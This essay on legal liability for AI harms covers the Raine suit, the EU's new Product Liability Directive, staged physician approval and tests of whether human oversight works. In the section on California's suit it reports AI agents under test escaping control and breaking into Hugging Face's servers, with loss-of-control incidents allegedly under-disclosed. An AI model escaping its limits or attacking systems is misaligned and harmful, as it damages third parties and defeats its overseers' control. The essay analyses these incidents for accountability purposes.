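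In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI designed it to foster psychological dependence. They accuse the company of wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product without adequate warning. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and argues that the boy broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help.

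If the parents prove their allegations, the defence that the user had the final say will be weak. A teenager in a crisis may have nothing comparable to the training a doctor uses to judge a model's advice, and the alleged defect is that the product made independent judgement harder. But a suicide usually has several causes, and a company that shows a user the right advice many times has done something to prevent it. The families therefore have to show that a different design would probably have changed the outcome, which is much harder than showing that particular replies were bad.

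### California's suit over OpenAI's agents

On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. No user followed advice in this case and nobody approved the attack, so only the people who built and ran the agents can be blamed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the break-in "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

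That allegation is a direct answer to the responsibility gap. California alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes destructively, deliberately removed their safeguards for experiments, and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. It does not claim that the company could have predicted what any particular agent would do. On this view, the models' unpredictability was a reason for OpenAI to take stronger precautions, so it does not excuse the harm.

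The suit has two legal grounds. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. The other is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's experiments pose to anyone with a computer on the internet.

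Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. It is also hard to judge the danger from a count of 80 without a description of each incident, which California complains it did not get.

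According to Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, OpenAI responded that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI". This objection has some basis, since other companies' agents have also escaped their limits, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

California is asking the court to stop the alleged practices, order the return of any profits from them, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted one violation by both defendants for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise about safety, it would be $5 billion. An order requiring secure test environments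 would do more to prevent another attack than a $400,000 penalty.

### How the EU's new directive treats software

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for injuries that their defective products cause, even if they were not careless. It explicitly covers software. According to the explanatory recitals in the law's full text, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), this includes software running in the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers.

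The new rules apply to products that first go on sale or into use on or after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". The original would have left products launched on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. A chatbot already on the market stays under the old rules unless it is substantially modified, including through continuous learning, in which case it counts as a new product.

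Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by a law firm, gives the position in late summer:

- Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.
- Twelve countries, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had drafts.
- Seven, including France and Austria, had taken only early steps.
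- Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no progress that the firm could find.

Germany's parliament passed its product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, no government bill was before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

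Several of the rules would help the patient in the hospital case. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm. This closes much of Matthias's gap in law, because the patient need not show that anyone could have predicted the error. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a notice advising doctors to check every dose would not be a complete defence. The recitals count a user's foreseeable lack of concentration as part of normal use, which may well include a tired doctor's quick approval.

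The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only needs to show that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely. The doctor's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owes the patient, although the developer might recover part of the money from others under national law. But if someone injures themselves by following a chatbot's advice, their own carelessness can reduce or cancel their compensation.

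A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The responsibility gap could persist where this defence applies. Countries may remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for most products. Developers already know that models invent facts and overlook information, so they would struggle to use the defence for those errors.

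A more basic uncertainty is whether bad advice makes software defective at all. The recitals exclude information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In the *Krone* case (2021), decided under the old directive, a reader was hurt after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's top court held that the false advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice likewise does not make the software defective. The better argument seems to be that the cases differ because the software produces the advice itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's advice. No court has yet settled the point under the new directive.

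The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, as similar cases in the EU would show.

| Harm | Could the directive apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A patient loses hearing after a wrong dose | Yes, if the software was defective | Personal injury |
| A chatbot's user develops a psychological illness | Yes, if doctors recognise the illness and a defect caused it | Counts as personal injury |
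| A traveller overpays for a flight | No | Purely financial loss |
| A client loses a case over invented citations | No | Purely financial loss |
| Agents under test break into a company's servers | No | Only natural persons can claim, and the property is professional |

Someone who resigns or sells a house on a chatbot's advice would have to rely on other law, such as the negligent misrepresentation rule in *Moffatt*. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after the agent incidents, including calls for it to cover harm during testing.

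European lawmakers are divided over AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison works for a break-in by AI agents but less well for advice, because every exploding charger is defective, whereas a model that gives one wrong dose in 10,000 might still be safer than the doctors who use it.

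### Handing over approval in stages

Responsibility can also move from doctors to a company in planned stages. Suppose a regulator lets a company's AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

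In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second, the physician can correct it only after it has been issued. In the third, most patients may never have a physician review their prescription, so there is no individual doctor to blame, and the case for holding the company responsible is much stronger. A written schedule at least makes this transfer of responsibility explicit. The same transfer can happen without anyone deciding on it in a hospital where doctors gradually stop checking prescriptions.

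The early stages provide limited evidence. If the physician finds no serious error in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% is probably acceptable for acne cream, but not for gentamicin. Both figures assume that the physician would notice an error. A physician who approves almost everything would report no errors whether the AI was excellent or poor.

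Sampling is slow to reveal a new fault. If an update made 1% of prescriptions wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, they would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad prescription. A sensible version of this scheme would return to full approval after every major update, because the results from the first 100 patients came from a different system.

### What would make human approval a real safeguard

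In experiments, people accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers, so a rule that "a human decides" may do little to reduce errors. Suppose a hospital's model recommends 10,000 doses a month and 100 are wrong. If doctors catch 20 of the errors, 80 still reach patients, and if they catch 90, ten do. In both cases the hospital could truthfully say that a doctor approved every dose given.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies can make matters worse by making faulty systems seem safe. He argues that agencies should have to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

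Time is one of three things a doctor's approval needs to have a chance of working. Approving 10,000 recommendations takes about 56 hours at 20 seconds each and 500 hours at three minutes each, and a hospital that bought the model to save labour will not want to spend 500 hours. It could instead have ordinary software pick out the 500 riskiest cases, such as patients with changing kidney function, and give doctors ten minutes for each, which would take about 83 hours. The remaining cases would get little or no human attention, so the hospital would have to accept responsibility for them openly.

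The doctor also needs information that does not come from the model. An explanation from the same model may repeat its mistake persuasively, and in the gentamicin case it would have cited the old blood tests. A screen showing the latest kidney results and their date would have been more useful. The doctor could also write down a dose before seeing the recommendation, so that any disagreement is visible.

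The last requirement is that the doctor has the authority to reject the model's advice. A doctor who has to justify every rejection to a manager, but never an approval, will learn to approve. The hospital should expect some rejections to be mistaken and has to count them too, because rejecting good advice can also injure patients.

The EU's AI Act contains similar requirements for high-risk systems. The people overseeing these systems need competence, training and authority. They must be able to override the output and should be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. But *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

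A hospital can test whether its doctors' approval works before the law settles the question. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and recording how many the screeners notice. A hospital could insert wrong doses for invented patients and record how many its doctors catch, using software that blocks the order if a doctor approves it. If doctors catch only a fifth of the planted errors even with more time and better information, the hospital has good evidence that approval is mostly a formality. It would then be unfair to blame a doctor for an error because the doctor signed the order.
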